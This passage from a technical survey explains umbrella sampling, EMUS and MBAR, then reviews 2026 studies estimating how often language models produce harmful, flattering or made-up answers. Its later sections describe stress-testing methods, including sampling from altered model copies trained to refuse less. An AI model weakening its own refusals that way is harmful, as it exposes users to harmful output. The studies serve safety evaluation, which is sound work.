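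EMUS draws as many states from window 3 as the user wants, then solves for the share of time the walk would spend there, without taking the walk. In the example, that share is only 0.9 percent, so measuring it by walking would take many steps. Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues note that because EMUS skips the walk, it can be precise even when the walk would move between windows very slowly.

EMUS cannot find the weights in ordinary stratified sampling because the strata do not overlap. Every state drawn from stratum i lies only in stratum i, so Fᵢᵢ is 1 and the other entries in row i are 0. F is then the identity matrix, so any set of weights solves zF = z.

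Suppose the evaluator in the example replaces the three windows with two strata, one containing cells 1 and 2 and the other containing cells 3 and 4. Sampling shows a ten-to-one split in the first stratum and a nine-to-one split in the second. The evaluator would see the same splits whether the strata had their true weights of 0.99 and 0.01 or weights of 0.5 each. But cell 4 has a probability of 0.001 under the true weights and 0.05 under equal weights. More draws from the strata can't show which weights are correct, so the weights have to come from another source, such as a traffic log.

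A single missing link causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If ten windows form two connected groups of five with no overlap between the groups, the samples determine the relative weights within each group but not between the groups.

The samples must also include states from the overlaps between windows. With only 20 draws from window 1, there is a 15 percent chance that none lands in cell 2. The estimated F₁₂ would then be zero, and the only solution to the equation would put all the weight on window 1, making the estimate for cell 4 zero. Dinner and colleagues define the estimated weights only when the sampled states connect all the windows in both directions.

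Weak overlaps are a milder form of this problem, since a very small entry in the matrix can have a large relative error. Lee, Santana-Gijzen and Weare (2026), in *Sampling with collective variables*, use a version of EMUS that sets such entries to zero and adds the removed amounts to the diagonal. Because traffic between each pair of windows is balanced, removing both directions of a weak link leaves the true weights unchanged, as long as the remaining links still connect all the windows. Lee and colleagues made this change to prove error bounds, and they do not show that EMUS needs it to work well in practice.

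### Consistent, but not unbiased

The last step of EMUS removes the effect of the bias functions, but the result is still biased in the statistical sense. Dinner and colleagues prove that EMUS is consistent. As the number of draws in every window grows, the estimated overlap matrix converges to the true one. Small changes in the matrix cause only small changes in the weights, so the weights and the final estimate converge too. This proof does not cover the average result at a fixed number of draws.

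EMUS estimates are biased because EMUS divides estimates by one another, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Suppose the true value of a fraction is 0.5, and its measured value is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The measured value is correct on average, but dividing it by its complement gives 0.67 or 1.5, which averages 1.08 instead of 1. The weights in the four-cell example come from divisions like this one. Choosing bias functions that add up to 1 removes the division in the final formula, but not the divisions that produce the weights.

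Ordinary stratified sampling avoids the problem because the evaluator already knows the weights, whereas EMUS estimates them from the same draws.

The bias is usually a minor concern. In the four-cell example with 1,000 independent draws per window, the estimate is about 0.2 percent too high on average, while its random error is 18 percent. With 100 times as many draws, the bias is about 100 times smaller but the random error is only 10 times smaller, so the bias matters even less.

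A simulation that fails to explore its whole window can cause much larger errors. Lee and colleagues treat this as a source of error separate from errors in the weights and ordinary sampling noise within the windows. If an MCMC chain stays in one part of a window, it draws from the wrong distribution. Running more steps helps only if the chain eventually reaches the rest of the window.

### WHAM, Vardi's estimator and MBAR

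Several other methods use the same samples as EMUS but calculate the weights differently. The most widely used in chemistry when Thiede and colleagues wrote was the weighted histogram analysis method, or WHAM, which Kumar and colleagues published in 1992. WHAM sorts the samples from each window into bins and combines the resulting histograms in a way that minimizes the statistical error. The combined histogram and the weights depend on each other, so the chemist starts with a guess and recalculates each in turn until the values converge. In Kumar and colleagues' test, this took fewer than ten rounds.

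WHAM's bins are a weakness because the method treats all the states in a bin as if they were alike. Shirts and Chodera (2008) explain in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states* that bins wide enough to hold many samples can introduce a substantial bias that is hard to assess.

A method without bins already existed in statistics. Vardi (1985), in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, considered samples from several weighted versions of one unknown distribution, where the statistician knows the weighting functions but not the distribution. This is the umbrella sampling problem in general form, with the bias functions as the weighting functions. Vardi looked for the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the distribution that would make the observed samples most probable. The weights then satisfy

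Zⱼ = Σ ψⱼ(x) / [Σₖ (Nₖ / Zₖ) ψₖ(x)],

where the outer sum runs over the sampled states from all the windows together. EMUS divides by the plain sum of the bias functions. Vardi's equation multiplies each bias function in that sum by Nₖ/Zₖ, which measures how heavily the user sampled window k compared with its natural probability. This makes better use of the data, but the unknown weights now appear on both sides, and a single eigenvector calculation can no longer find them.

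Shirts and Chodera brought this approach into chemistry as the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR. The name refers to Bennett's older method for combining two simulations, which MBAR extends to any number. Since the states in an MCMC sample are not independent, MBAR replaces each Nₖ with an estimate of the window's effective number of independent samples. Shirts and Chodera also show that WHAM becomes MBAR as the bins shrink to zero width.

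EMUS is the first step of an iteration that leads to MBAR. Thiede and colleagues begin by guessing that each window's weight is proportional to its number of independent samples. This makes all the multipliers Nₖ/Zₖ equal, so they cancel out and leave the ordinary overlap matrix. Solving for its eigenvector gives the EMUS weights. They put these weights into the multipliers, calculate a new matrix, solve again and repeat. If the weights stop changing, they satisfy the MBAR equation. Thiede and colleagues have no proof that the iteration always converges, but they prove that stopping after any fixed number of steps gives a consistent estimate.

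The test ran the whole calculation 100 times on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule, with 20 windows along one of its angles. EMUS and WHAM converged to the same free energies, though EMUS generally had a somewhat larger random error. MBAR's results were virtually identical to WHAM's. A second step of the iteration reduced EMUS's error to WHAM's level. Full convergence took nine steps on average and never more than fifteen.

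In the four-cell example, further steps would change nothing, because each pair of neighbouring windows shares a single cell, so there is only one way to work out each ratio from the samples. The methods' answers differ when several windows cover the same states and their samples give slightly different ratios.

Extra steps take little computation, so the main reason to stop at the first is that the result is easier to analyse. A single eigenvector equation lets the user trace how an error in one window affects the final estimate. *Accurate modeling of grazing transits using umbrella sampling* (2022), a study of planets that cross only the edge of their star, uses EMUS for this reason and for its speed.

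MBAR, like EMUS, estimates its weights from the samples, so at a finite sample size it can be slightly off on average. *Reweighting from the mixture distribution* (2017) calls MBAR "provably the lowest variance unbiased estimator", but in their original paper Shirts and Chodera claim this only in the limit of large samples. *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020) uses the more accurate term "asymptotically unbiased".

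Shirts and Chodera, who developed the theory of MBAR, also tried it on laboratory measurements. An optical trap pulled on a hairpin-shaped piece of DNA with 16 different constant forces while an instrument recorded how far the molecule stretched. Each force acted as a bias function. In the poorly sampled range of lengths, combining all 16 recordings gave error bars more than ten times smaller than using only the recording at the force of interest.

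Shirts and Chodera did not know the DNA's energy function, so they could not have calculated the probability of any of its shapes. They did not need to, because the unknown part of the energy was the same in every recording and cancelled out of the equations. Their samples came from the physical DNA, in the right proportions at each force. A computer simulation has no physical molecule to sample from, and an MCMC chain can replace it only if π has an explicit density.

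## How small a probability can EMUS reach, and under what conditions?

EMUS has no fixed lower limit on the probabilities it can estimate. When its conditions hold, estimating a probability of one in a trillion may take only four times as many samples as estimating one in a million, whereas direct sampling would need a million times as many. These conditions are strict. The most important is that the simulation in each window explores the whole window, which is hard to check from the samples alone.

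### Many moderate ratios instead of one tiny probability

If the four-cell example had seven cells, each a tenth as probable as the one before, the last cell would have a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Six windows, each covering two neighbouring cells, would connect the first cell to the last. In each window, about one draw in eleven would land in the rarer cell, so the evaluator would measure six ratios of one to ten.

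If a window has n independent draws, the relative variance of its ratio (the square of the relative error) is about 12.1/n. The probability of the last cell depends on the product of all six ratios. When errors are small and independent, the relative variance of a product is the sum of the relative variances of its factors. The total here is about 70/n, slightly less than six times 12.1/n, because part of the first window's error cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A relative error of 10 percent is a relative variance of 0.01, so reaching it takes about 7,000 draws per window, or about 42,000 in total, compared with about 110 million for direct sampling.

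With twelve windows instead of six, the last cell has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹³. EMUS would need about 171,000 draws, while direct sampling would need about 110 trillion. The EMUS figure is roughly four times as many as with six windows, because there are twice as many windows and each needs twice as many draws, since twice as many errors add up.

The size of the steps matters too. In each row of this table, the last cell has a probability close to one in a million:

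| Each cell is rarer by a factor of | Windows | Total draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 148,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 42,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 91,000 |

If adjacent cells differ in probability by a factor of 100, only one draw in 101 lands in the rarer cell, so measuring each ratio takes many draws. Reducing the factor to two means each ratio needs far fewer draws, but there are then nineteen ratios to measure, and their errors accumulate.

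More windows are not always better. Thiede and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a scaling argument: the errors from combining the windows limit how much time extra windows can save. According to Dinner and colleagues, a widely accepted argument in chemistry had misjudged the benefit of adding windows. It correctly described how narrower windows reduce the sampling error within each window, but not how sensitive the final answer is to those errors.

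How much narrower windows speed up sampling within each window also depends on how the chain moves. When the window is half as wide, an idealised chain that moves continuously needs about a quarter of the time to reach the same precision, but a Metropolis–Hastings chain whose steps shrink in proportion to the window may gain nothing.

### What determines the error

The seven-cell calculation assumed independent draws and a simple row of windows. For the general case, Thiede and colleagues derived a central limit theorem, and Dinner and colleagues gave a full proof with an exact formula for the variance. The theorem states that, as the total number of samples N grows, the error of the EMUS estimate approaches a bell curve centred on zero, with

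variance of the estimate ≈ (1/N) Σ χᵢ² / κᵢ, summed over all windows i.

Here κᵢ is the share of the samples that come from window i, and χᵢ² measures how much random fluctuations in that window affect the final estimate, through the window's own average or through the weights of all the windows. Correlation between neighbouring states in the chain also increases χᵢ².

The formula has the same form as the variance in stratified sampling, so Neyman's argument gives the best allocation, with κᵢ proportional to χᵢ. The formula assumes that the simulations in different windows are independent. In a common variant, neighbouring simulations periodically swap states, which changes the form of the variance.

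The exact formula does not make it obvious how the choice of windows affects the error. For that, Dinner and colleagues derive an upper bound. If g is 1 for the rare event and 0 otherwise, and the bias functions add up to 1 at every state, the bound for large N is

relative variance ≤ (2/N) Σ (1/κᵢ) [Cᵢ zᵢ²/p² + Tᵢ Σ 1/Fᵢⱼ],

where the inner sum covers the other windows j that overlap window i. Cᵢ is the variance of g along the chain in window i, and Tᵢ measures how much correlation in that chain inflates the errors in the overlaps.

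The first term in the brackets stays moderate if the event is reasonably common in the windows where it occurs. In the seven-cell example, only the last window contains the rare cell, and that window's weight is eleven times p. The second term depends on the overlaps. An overlap of 0.1 adds 10 to the inner sum, while an overlap of 0.001 adds 1,000. If every overlap is moderate, p never appears in the bound on its own.

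The bound above is too pessimistic in one respect. A sharper version replaces Fᵢⱼ with the probability that a random walk between windows, starting in window i, reaches window j before it returns to i. A weak direct overlap between two windows matters little if there is a good route between them through other windows. When the windows lie in a single row, there is no other route, so every overlap between neighbours matters.

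### How the cost grows for rarer events

Dinner and colleagues then apply the bound to the tail of a distribution. In their Theorem 5, the state is a single nonnegative number x, and the goal is to estimate the probability that x is at least M. As M increases, the event becomes rarer.

If the density of x is written as e⁻ⱽ⁽ˣ⁾, the slope of V is the relative rate at which the density falls. The theorem divides the range from 0 to M into K equal steps, where K is M times the steepest slope of V in that range, rounded up, so the density changes by at most a factor of about 2.7 over one step. Most windows cover two steps, two windows extend to infinity, and each of the K + 2 windows receives the same number of samples.

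Under these conditions, the relative variance of the EMUS estimate is at most CK²/N for large N, where C is a constant that does not depend on M. For direct sampling, the relative variance grows at least exponentially with M.

For a bell-curve tail, with density proportional to exp(−x²), K is about 2M² and the logarithm of 1/p is about M². K is therefore roughly proportional to the number of zeros after the decimal point in p. Reducing p from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles K and quadruples the bound, as in the example with cells.

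The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- Beyond some point, the density keeps falling at a rate that never slows down. Exponential and bell-curve tails qualify, but a tail that gradually flattens out does not.
- The rate of decline does not increase too abruptly. This guarantees that the windows at the far end keep a reasonable overlap. Narrower steps would not guarantee it, because one of the infinite windows would then share less of its probability with the window before it.
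- The chain in every window samples well. Dinner and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised process in bounded windows. For the infinite windows they expect it to hold but do not prove it. Independent draws would satisfy it automatically.

In most applications the state is far more complicated than one number, and the user places windows along a coordinate calculated from it. Dinner and colleagues say the natural coordinate is the quantity whose tail the user wants to measure. The argument for EMUS still applies with this choice, provided that the windows are no harder to sample than the original distribution, but with a complicated state they can easily be harder.

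### A test on postage stamps

Dinner and colleagues tested EMUS on a statistical model of the thickness of 485 postage stamps. The model describes the thicknesses as a mixture of three bell curves and has nine unknown parameters, including the mean and precision (the inverse of the variance) of each curve. The Bayesian posterior distribution assigns a probability density to every combination of parameter values, given the data. MCMC can sample from this distribution because its density is explicit.

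The researchers first wanted to find the distribution of the mean of the middle curve. They used that mean as the coordinate and covered it with 201 windows, a number they chose by looking at the overlaps between neighbouring windows. The smallest overlaps were about 0.004 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. In each window, they ran a chain for 3,000 steps to let it settle, then collected data for another 100,000. Each step moved a group of 100 linked sets of parameters.

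The comparison was a set of 100 long MCMC chains run directly on the whole posterior. These were slightly more accurate than EMUS near the most probable value of the mean, but far less accurate in the tails. This agrees with the theory, since direct sampling already draws most of its samples from common values, while EMUS spreads its samples out and also has to estimate the weights.

The researchers' second goal was to find the distribution of the first curve's precision. They again used the quantity they were studying as the coordinate, this time with 50 windows and 200,000 recorded steps in each. They started in a window near the centre and worked outwards, using sampled states from each window to start the chains in the next. When they tried to calculate the error, they found that some chains were converging very slowly.

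Repeating the calculation from the window at the far left should have given the same result apart from sampling noise, but the two results differed clearly over part of the range. In the windows where the problem arose, the two sets of chains had visited completely different values of the second curve's precision.

The cause was a barrier that the coordinate did not capture. With the precision of the first curve held fixed, the model could fit the stamps between 60 and 85 micrometres thick with either one bell curve or two. Both fits were plausible, but the parameter values between them were very improbable. Each chain stayed with the fit it started from, so each calculation missed part of the distribution. The researchers gave no error bars for these two calculations because the barrier prevented accurate error estimates.

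They fixed the problem by using the precisions of both curves as coordinates, with a 50 by 50 grid of windows. They left out windows where they found no states to start from and sampled the remaining 1,397. Calculations started from the two earlier sets of samples now gave distributions that differed by only about a tenth of an order of magnitude. EMUS was again much more accurate than direct sampling in the tails.

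Each grid calculation took about 9.8 million steps, including the time for chains to settle, compared with about 10.2 million for each failed calculation. The improvement therefore came from better windows, although the grid also benefited from states that the failed calculations had found. Direct sampling also failed, as one long chain on the whole posterior stayed near a single fit throughout.

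### A guarantee at a finite sample size

A central limit theorem describes what happens as the number of samples grows without limit, so it doesn't show how many samples are enough. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published the first guarantee for EMUS that holds at a finite sample size and covers both slow exploration and rare events.

The user chooses a permitted error ε and a permitted chance δ that the calculation misses it. With suitable windows and enough samples, the EMUS estimate satisfies

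|log(estimate) − log(true value)| ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε is 0.1, the estimate lies between about 0.90 and 1.11 times the true value, however small that value is.

For a fixed number of coordinates, the required number of samples grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. It also depends polynomially on the size of the region the windows cover, how smoothly probability varies across that region, and the shape of the rare event. The probability p does not appear directly in the bound, but rarer events usually still need more samples because they tend to lie farther from the common states or where the probability falls more steeply.

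The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A grid with 50 windows along each coordinate has 2,500 windows for two coordinates and 125,000 for three, and the bound on the number of samples per window also increases. Lee and colleagues consider this acceptable because users rarely choose more than three coordinates. The full state can have many more variables than that.

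This result helps explain how the amount of sampling required grows, but it is not a practical guide to sample sizes. For one coordinate and a permitted error of 0.1, the explicit formula for rare events requires more than 10¹⁸ samples per window, whereas direct sampling of a one-in-a-million event requires about 10⁸ in total. The formula gives a number of samples that is enough even in the worst case, and the stamp calculations worked with far fewer.

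### What the coordinate has to do

The guarantee requires an explicit probability density. It also covers only states described by continuous variables, so it does not apply to text unless someone extends the proof. The remaining conditions concern the coordinate and the quantity being measured.

The windows must cover nearly all of the probability and nearly all of the rare event. Otherwise, EMUS could give a precise estimate for the region it covered but miss most of the failures. Lee and colleagues use bell-curve windows, which extend to infinity, but all the bias functions are almost zero far from their centres. EMUS divides by the sum of these functions, so a few samples far from the centres could dominate the estimate. The theorem avoids this by restricting the calculation to a chosen region.

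Within that region, probability must vary smoothly along the coordinate and must not fall too steeply. If it dropped by a factor of a million over a very short distance, hardly any samples from the window on the more probable side would land in the next one. The coordinate must also change smoothly with the state, without flat spots where it barely moves whichever way the state changes.

A chain that moves only among states with the same coordinate value must mix fast, meaning that its position soon barely depends on where it started. In the stamp model, the precision of the first curve fails this condition when used as the only coordinate, because states with the same precision fall into two groups that a chain can hardly move between. The windows can help a chain move along the coordinate, but not across barriers in other directions.

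The last condition is that the measured quantity must vary little among states with the same coordinate value. If one state in a million at some value has an enormous effect on the average, a chain can sample the common states at that value well and still miss that rare one.

Lee and colleagues state this condition in two forms. Their simplified theorem requires the quantity to be exactly the same for all states with the same coordinate value. It covers two kinds of quantity:

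- The quantity can be positive everywhere and change smoothly along the coordinate.
- It can be a yes-or-no event, if the event occupies a single convex region of coordinate values. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The region must also not be too thin, since windows could easily miss a narrow sliver.

With one coordinate, a convex region is an interval, such as all scores above 0.9. If failures occurred both above 0.9 and between 0.2 and 0.3, a user could treat the two intervals as separate events and add their probabilities.

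The general theorem for smooth, positive quantities relaxes the condition by letting the quantity vary among states with the same coordinate value, as long as the variation is small compared with how quickly chains mix among them. The bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the allowed variation, so this helps only when the variation is mild. For yes-or-no events, the coordinate must still completely determine whether the event occurs.

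The guarantee also assumes independent samples within each window. With real chains, users can come close to this by keeping only widely spaced states.

### Warning signs in practice

Users can check for weak overlap in the estimated overlap matrix. With n independent draws, the relative error of an entry Fᵢⱼ is at most about 1/√(nFᵢⱼ). For the smallest overlap in the stamp calculation, 0.004, this bound is 50 percent with 1,000 draws and 5 percent with 100,000. Moving the windows closer together or widening them increases the overlap. Drawing more samples from the windows on either side of a weak overlap reduces the error.

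Another warning sign is that one window accounts for most of the error. The user can check this with the central limit theorem by calculating how much each sampled state raises or lowers the final estimate, then measuring how much these effects fluctuate along the chain. This gives an estimate of χᵢ² for each window.

Suppose six windows have equal numbers of samples, and one accounts for 90 percent of the variance while the others share the rest equally. Reallocating the same total in the best proportions would cut the variance by more than half. That window may be so noisy because of a barrier that the coordinate does not capture, which is worth checking.

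These error estimates also have weaknesses. Dinner and colleagues found that a standard matrix calculation was too inaccurate to give reliable error bars for their 201 windows, so they had to refine its output. More seriously, a chain that never crosses a barrier contains no information about the other side. Its fluctuations may look small, and its window may appear to add little to the error.

For this reason, users should also check whether the estimate changes as the chains get longer. If doubling their length moves the estimate by much more than its error bar, the shorter chains had probably not explored their windows. But an estimate can also stay stable because every chain is stuck in the same place.

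Dinner and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation from different starting points, which is how they discovered the problem in the stamp model. If the results disagree, comparing the sampled states can show which coordinate is missing. If they agree, the starting points may still have been too similar, because chains that all start on the same side of a barrier can give similar results while missing the other side.

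## What have such methods achieved when the prompt is held fixed?

In 2026, several groups used importance sampling, umbrella sampling and a related splitting method to estimate r(x), the failure probability of a single prompt x. On artificial events with known probabilities, the methods at their best needed over a million times fewer samples than direct sampling, not counting the computation used to prepare them. On harmful text, they typically needed about 2 to 20 times fewer samples, though some set-ups did worse than direct sampling.

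Answers to a fixed prompt are the easy case because anyone who can see the token probabilities can calculate M(y | x) exactly, and the model can restart from any point in the text. Given the prompt and the first 40 tokens of an answer, it generates new endings with the same probabilities as it normally would after that opening. Chemists lack both advantages, since they usually know the probability of a molecular shape only up to a constant factor, and they cannot draw independent shapes from the right distribution.

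### Umbrella sampling on children's stories

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied umbrella sampling to TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. Each answer was a 100-token continuation of the same prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros in a forest.

They asked how often the model writes something far too difficult for a child. To measure difficulty they used the automated readability index, which estimates the reading level a text requires:

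index = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

They capped the index at 15, just above the level of a university student. In a parallel experiment, the score was the story's log probability under the model.

Each window used the bias function ψ(y) = exp(λ s(y)) rather than a bell curve placed along the score. Here s(y) is the score of story y, and λ sets the strength of the bias. This is called exponential tilting. With λ = 1, the bias function is about 22,000 times as large for a story that scores ten points higher than another. A negative λ favours low scores, and λ = 0 gives back the original model. Dorman and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative values of λ.

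To sample from a tilted distribution, they ran MCMC chains that rewrite part of a story at each step:

1. Pick a random point in the current story.
2. Keep the text before that point and have the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new story with probability min{1, exp(λ(s_new − s_old))}. Otherwise keep the old one and count it again.

With λ = 0.5, the chain always accepts a story that is harder to read, and it accepts one that scores two points lower 37 percent of the time. Each chain started with the weakest tilt and moved to stronger ones, beginning each from the last story it had reached.

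The chains produced about 8 million stories per score. Each step rewrites half a story on average, so this took about 4 × 10⁸ tokens. For comparison, the researchers spent roughly the same number of tokens on 4.2 million direct samples. They used MBAR to combine the chains' stories with another 200,000 direct samples.

Direct sampling left many score ranges in the tails empty. The MBAR estimates extended to scores with densities orders of magnitude lower, including reading levels beyond any in the training stories, and had much narrower error bars in the tails. In tests on four other prompts, which used shorter chains, the method again reached further into the tails than direct sampling in nearly every case.

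The accuracy of these tail estimates is harder to judge, because direct sampling could not reach far enough into the tail to check them. Doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

Convergence was slow partly because strongly tilted chains often got stuck in repetitive text. In one story the syllable "ru" repeats more than 50 times, forming a single very long word that makes the readability index very high. Once the repetition has started, the model also assigns high probability to more of it. Almost any new ending would score lower, so the chain rejects it. The openings of stories also change very slowly, because only about a tenth of the proposals alter any of the first ten tokens, and those proposals discard nearly everything that made the story extreme.

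### Why the model's own probability cancels

The acceptance rule in step 3 does not contain M(y | x), although the chain samples from a distribution that depends on it. To see why, we can split the current story y into an opening a and an ending b. Its probability is M(a | x) M(b | x, a), and the target density is this probability times ψ(y).

For a given cutting point, the probability of proposing a new ending b′ is proportional to M(b′ | x, a), because the model itself writes the ending. The probability of the reverse change is proportional to M(b | x, a). Putting all this into the Metropolis–Hastings ratio gives

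[ψ(y′) M(a | x) M(b′ | x, a) × M(b | x, a)] / [ψ(y) M(a | x) M(b | x, a) × M(b′ | x, a)] = ψ(y′) / ψ(y).

Every factor of M cancels between the numerator and denominator, leaving the ratio of the bias functions, exp(λ(s_new − s_old)).

Computing the weights does not require M either. Every window's distribution is M multiplied by a known function, so M cancels when MBAR compares the windows with one another or with the original model. Vardi's equation for the Zₖ contains only the bias functions and the sample counts. After solving it, MBAR weights each sampled story y in proportion to 1/Σ(Nₖ/Zₖ)ψₖ(y). EMUS could use the same stories, since its overlap matrix also depends only on the bias functions.

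Shirts and Chodera's DNA experiment worked for the same reason, with a physical molecule in place of the language model. An evaluator could run this method without access to the model's weights or token probabilities, as long as the model will continue a story from a chosen point. If a different model writes the new endings, perhaps because it is cheaper, the probabilities no longer cancel and the evaluator needs the token probabilities of both models.

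### When the failure is a yes-or-no event

Exponential tilting moves a chain gradually towards higher scores, but a harm judge that returns only 0 or 1 provides no intermediate scores to guide it. All harmless answers have the same bias, so the chain moves among them as it would under the original model until it happens to produce a failure. Dorman and colleagues recommend tilting on a smoother substitute score, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text, and then applying the yes-or-no judgement to the sampled answers.

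Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested the method on events whose probabilities they could verify. Each event was the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a short answer. At every step, the model assigns a probability to that token coming next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears or the answer ends, then averaging the totals over many ordinary answers, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Every answer contributes to the estimate, even if the token appears in none of them, so the estimate is precise for events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

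Dorman and colleagues' method was accurate for moderately common tokens, but it never produced the event for tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues suggest that changing one stretch of text at a time makes isolated groups of answers hard to find.

The budget was also small, at 1.38 times that of one estimate by Yang and colleagues' own method. Judging by the figures they report, this is on the order of 100,000 ordinary answers. With that many answers, direct sampling would also start to miss events with probabilities around 10⁻⁵. The test therefore provides no evidence that the chains helped with these events, but it does not show what they would find with the 8 million stories used in the original study.

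### Importance sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues estimated the failure probability of five models on each of the 313 harmful requests described earlier. For each model, they drew answers from q, an altered copy that refuses less often, and weighted each harmful answer by M(y | x)/q(y | x). The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

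The ratio is a product with one factor per token, so small differences accumulate. If the original model gives each token 2 percent more probability than the altered one does, the ratio for a 300-token answer is about 380. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blended the two models' probabilities at each token and let the altered model write only the first part of an answer before the original took over. After the switch, the remaining factors equal 1 because both probabilities are the same. Switching partway suits refusals, which usually come at the beginning of an answer. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and kept them for the rest.

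With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling of 10,000 answers. Overall, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On harmless questions that could lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The evidence is strongest for failure probabilities of about one in a thousand or more. At one in a thousand, 10,000 direct samples contain about ten failures, which gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in a thousand. At one in 10,000, the same number of samples contains one failure on average and none 37 percent of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures in the direct sample, so the remaining direct estimates at this rate are about 60 percent too high on average.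 For one request to the model Phi-4, they report a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which direct sampling could not confirm.

Importance sampling can also go wrong without the results showing it. Suppose a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers, and half of these failures begin with a disclaimer and half with a story. The altered model produces the first kind in half of its answers but the second kind only once in a million answers. With 1,000 samples, the evaluator will almost certainly see only failures that begin with a disclaimer. These failures all have similar weights, so the estimate looks precise, but it is close to 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value.

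About one test in 1,000 includes a story. That answer has a weight of 50 and raises that test's estimate to about 0.05, or 500 times the true value. The average over all tests is correct, as the theory predicts, but no individual test gives the correct estimate.

Yang and colleagues designed their method to address this problem. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The penalty grows automatically when the importance weights become too uneven. The penalty cannot recover a kind of answer that the training never finds, and Yang and colleagues note that the observed weights may look even when such answers are missing.

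They tested it on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers from GPT-2, about 1,100 samples were enough for the estimate to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability 95 percent of the time. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the altered model, the method reduced computation by a factor of about 950. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, the average reduction in samples was more than a million-fold.

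These are the rarest language-model events for which any study in this group has checked estimates. They are also unusually easy to train for, because the model's probability for the chosen token directly measures how close the model is to producing the event. When the event required three particular tokens, the saving was at most 35-fold, and for the more common combinations training took far more computation than it saved. A harmful answer can take many more forms than a combination of three tokens.

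### Splitting and merging partial answers

Liu and colleagues, in their work on weighted ensembles, avoid both altered models and MCMC. The original model writes every token, but the evaluator stops it at intervals to decide which partial answers deserve more attention. The method comes from simulations of proteins and works as follows:

1. Start N empty answers, each with weight 1/N.
2. Have the model extend each answer by a fixed number of tokens.
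3. Sort the partial answers into bins according to how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing from the bin's partial answers, with repetition, in proportion to their weights. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose there are eight partial answers, each with weight 1/8, and one looks dangerous. After step 4, that one has four copies, each with weight 1/32. Ordinary answers now fill four places instead of seven, each with weight 7/32, so the total weight is still 1. The model then writes a different ending for each of the four copies, and each harmful ending adds 1/32 to the estimate instead of 1/8.

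The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. Let v be the probability that a partial answer will end in failure, and multiply each partial answer's weight by its v. The sum of these products starts at r(x), because every answer is empty. As the model writes more text, each v may change, but its expected value stays the same. Drawing copies within a bin in proportion to weight, then sharing the bin's weight equally among them, also leaves the bin's contribution to the sum unchanged on average. When the answers are complete, v is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, so the sum equals the estimate.

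The bins are strata of partial answers. They do not overlap, and the evaluator doesn't need to know their weights in advance, because the partial answers carry their weights with them from the start. The precision also follows a familiar formula. For large N,

variance ≈ (1/N) Σ W_b² (U_b + V_b) / α_b, summed over all checkpoints and bins b.

Here W_b is the true share of partial answers that fall in bin b, and α_b is the share of places the bin receives. V_b measures how much v differs within the bin, and U_b measures how much the next stretch of text will change v. As in ordinary stratified sampling, good bins group answers with similar chances of failure.

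A harm score is a poor guide early in an answer, since the first few words of a story may be harmless even if the rest is not. Liu and colleagues therefore grouped early partial answers by the model's internal activations, which can carry information about how the text will continue, and switched to the harm score later.

The first test of the method used toxic stories generated by TinyStories-33M. For one prompt, about 1.05 million direct samples gave a failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of the new method used 14,336 samples. With the best bins, direct sampling would have needed 2.2 times as many samples for the same precision. The new method was less efficient than direct sampling with the other bins. Direct sampling would have needed only 0.38 times as many samples to match it when bins were based only on the harm score, and 0.18 times as many when bins were random.

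Even with the best bins, the estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The average over about 40 runs differed from the direct estimate by only 4 percent, but this agreement is partly luck, because the direct estimate rests on 13 failures and has a relative error of about 28 percent.

A clearer benefit is that fewer runs gave an estimated failure rate of zero. Direct sampling with 14,336 answers would find no failures, and so give an estimate of zero, about 84 percent of the time, compared with only about 3 percent of runs with the best bins.

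Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.6, slightly worse than direct sampling. The original study reported a 10- to 20-fold saving, but it used different models and tasks, and the method depends heavily on how well the altered model suits the failures in question.

The failures were much more common on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows results for three categories of harmful request, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The last column is the standard error that direct sampling would have with 1,024 samples, calculated from the reference rate.

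| Category | Reference from 10,000 direct samples | Weighted ensemble | Altered-model importance sampling | Error of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23 ± 0.52% | 1.79 ± 0.63% | ± 0.50% |
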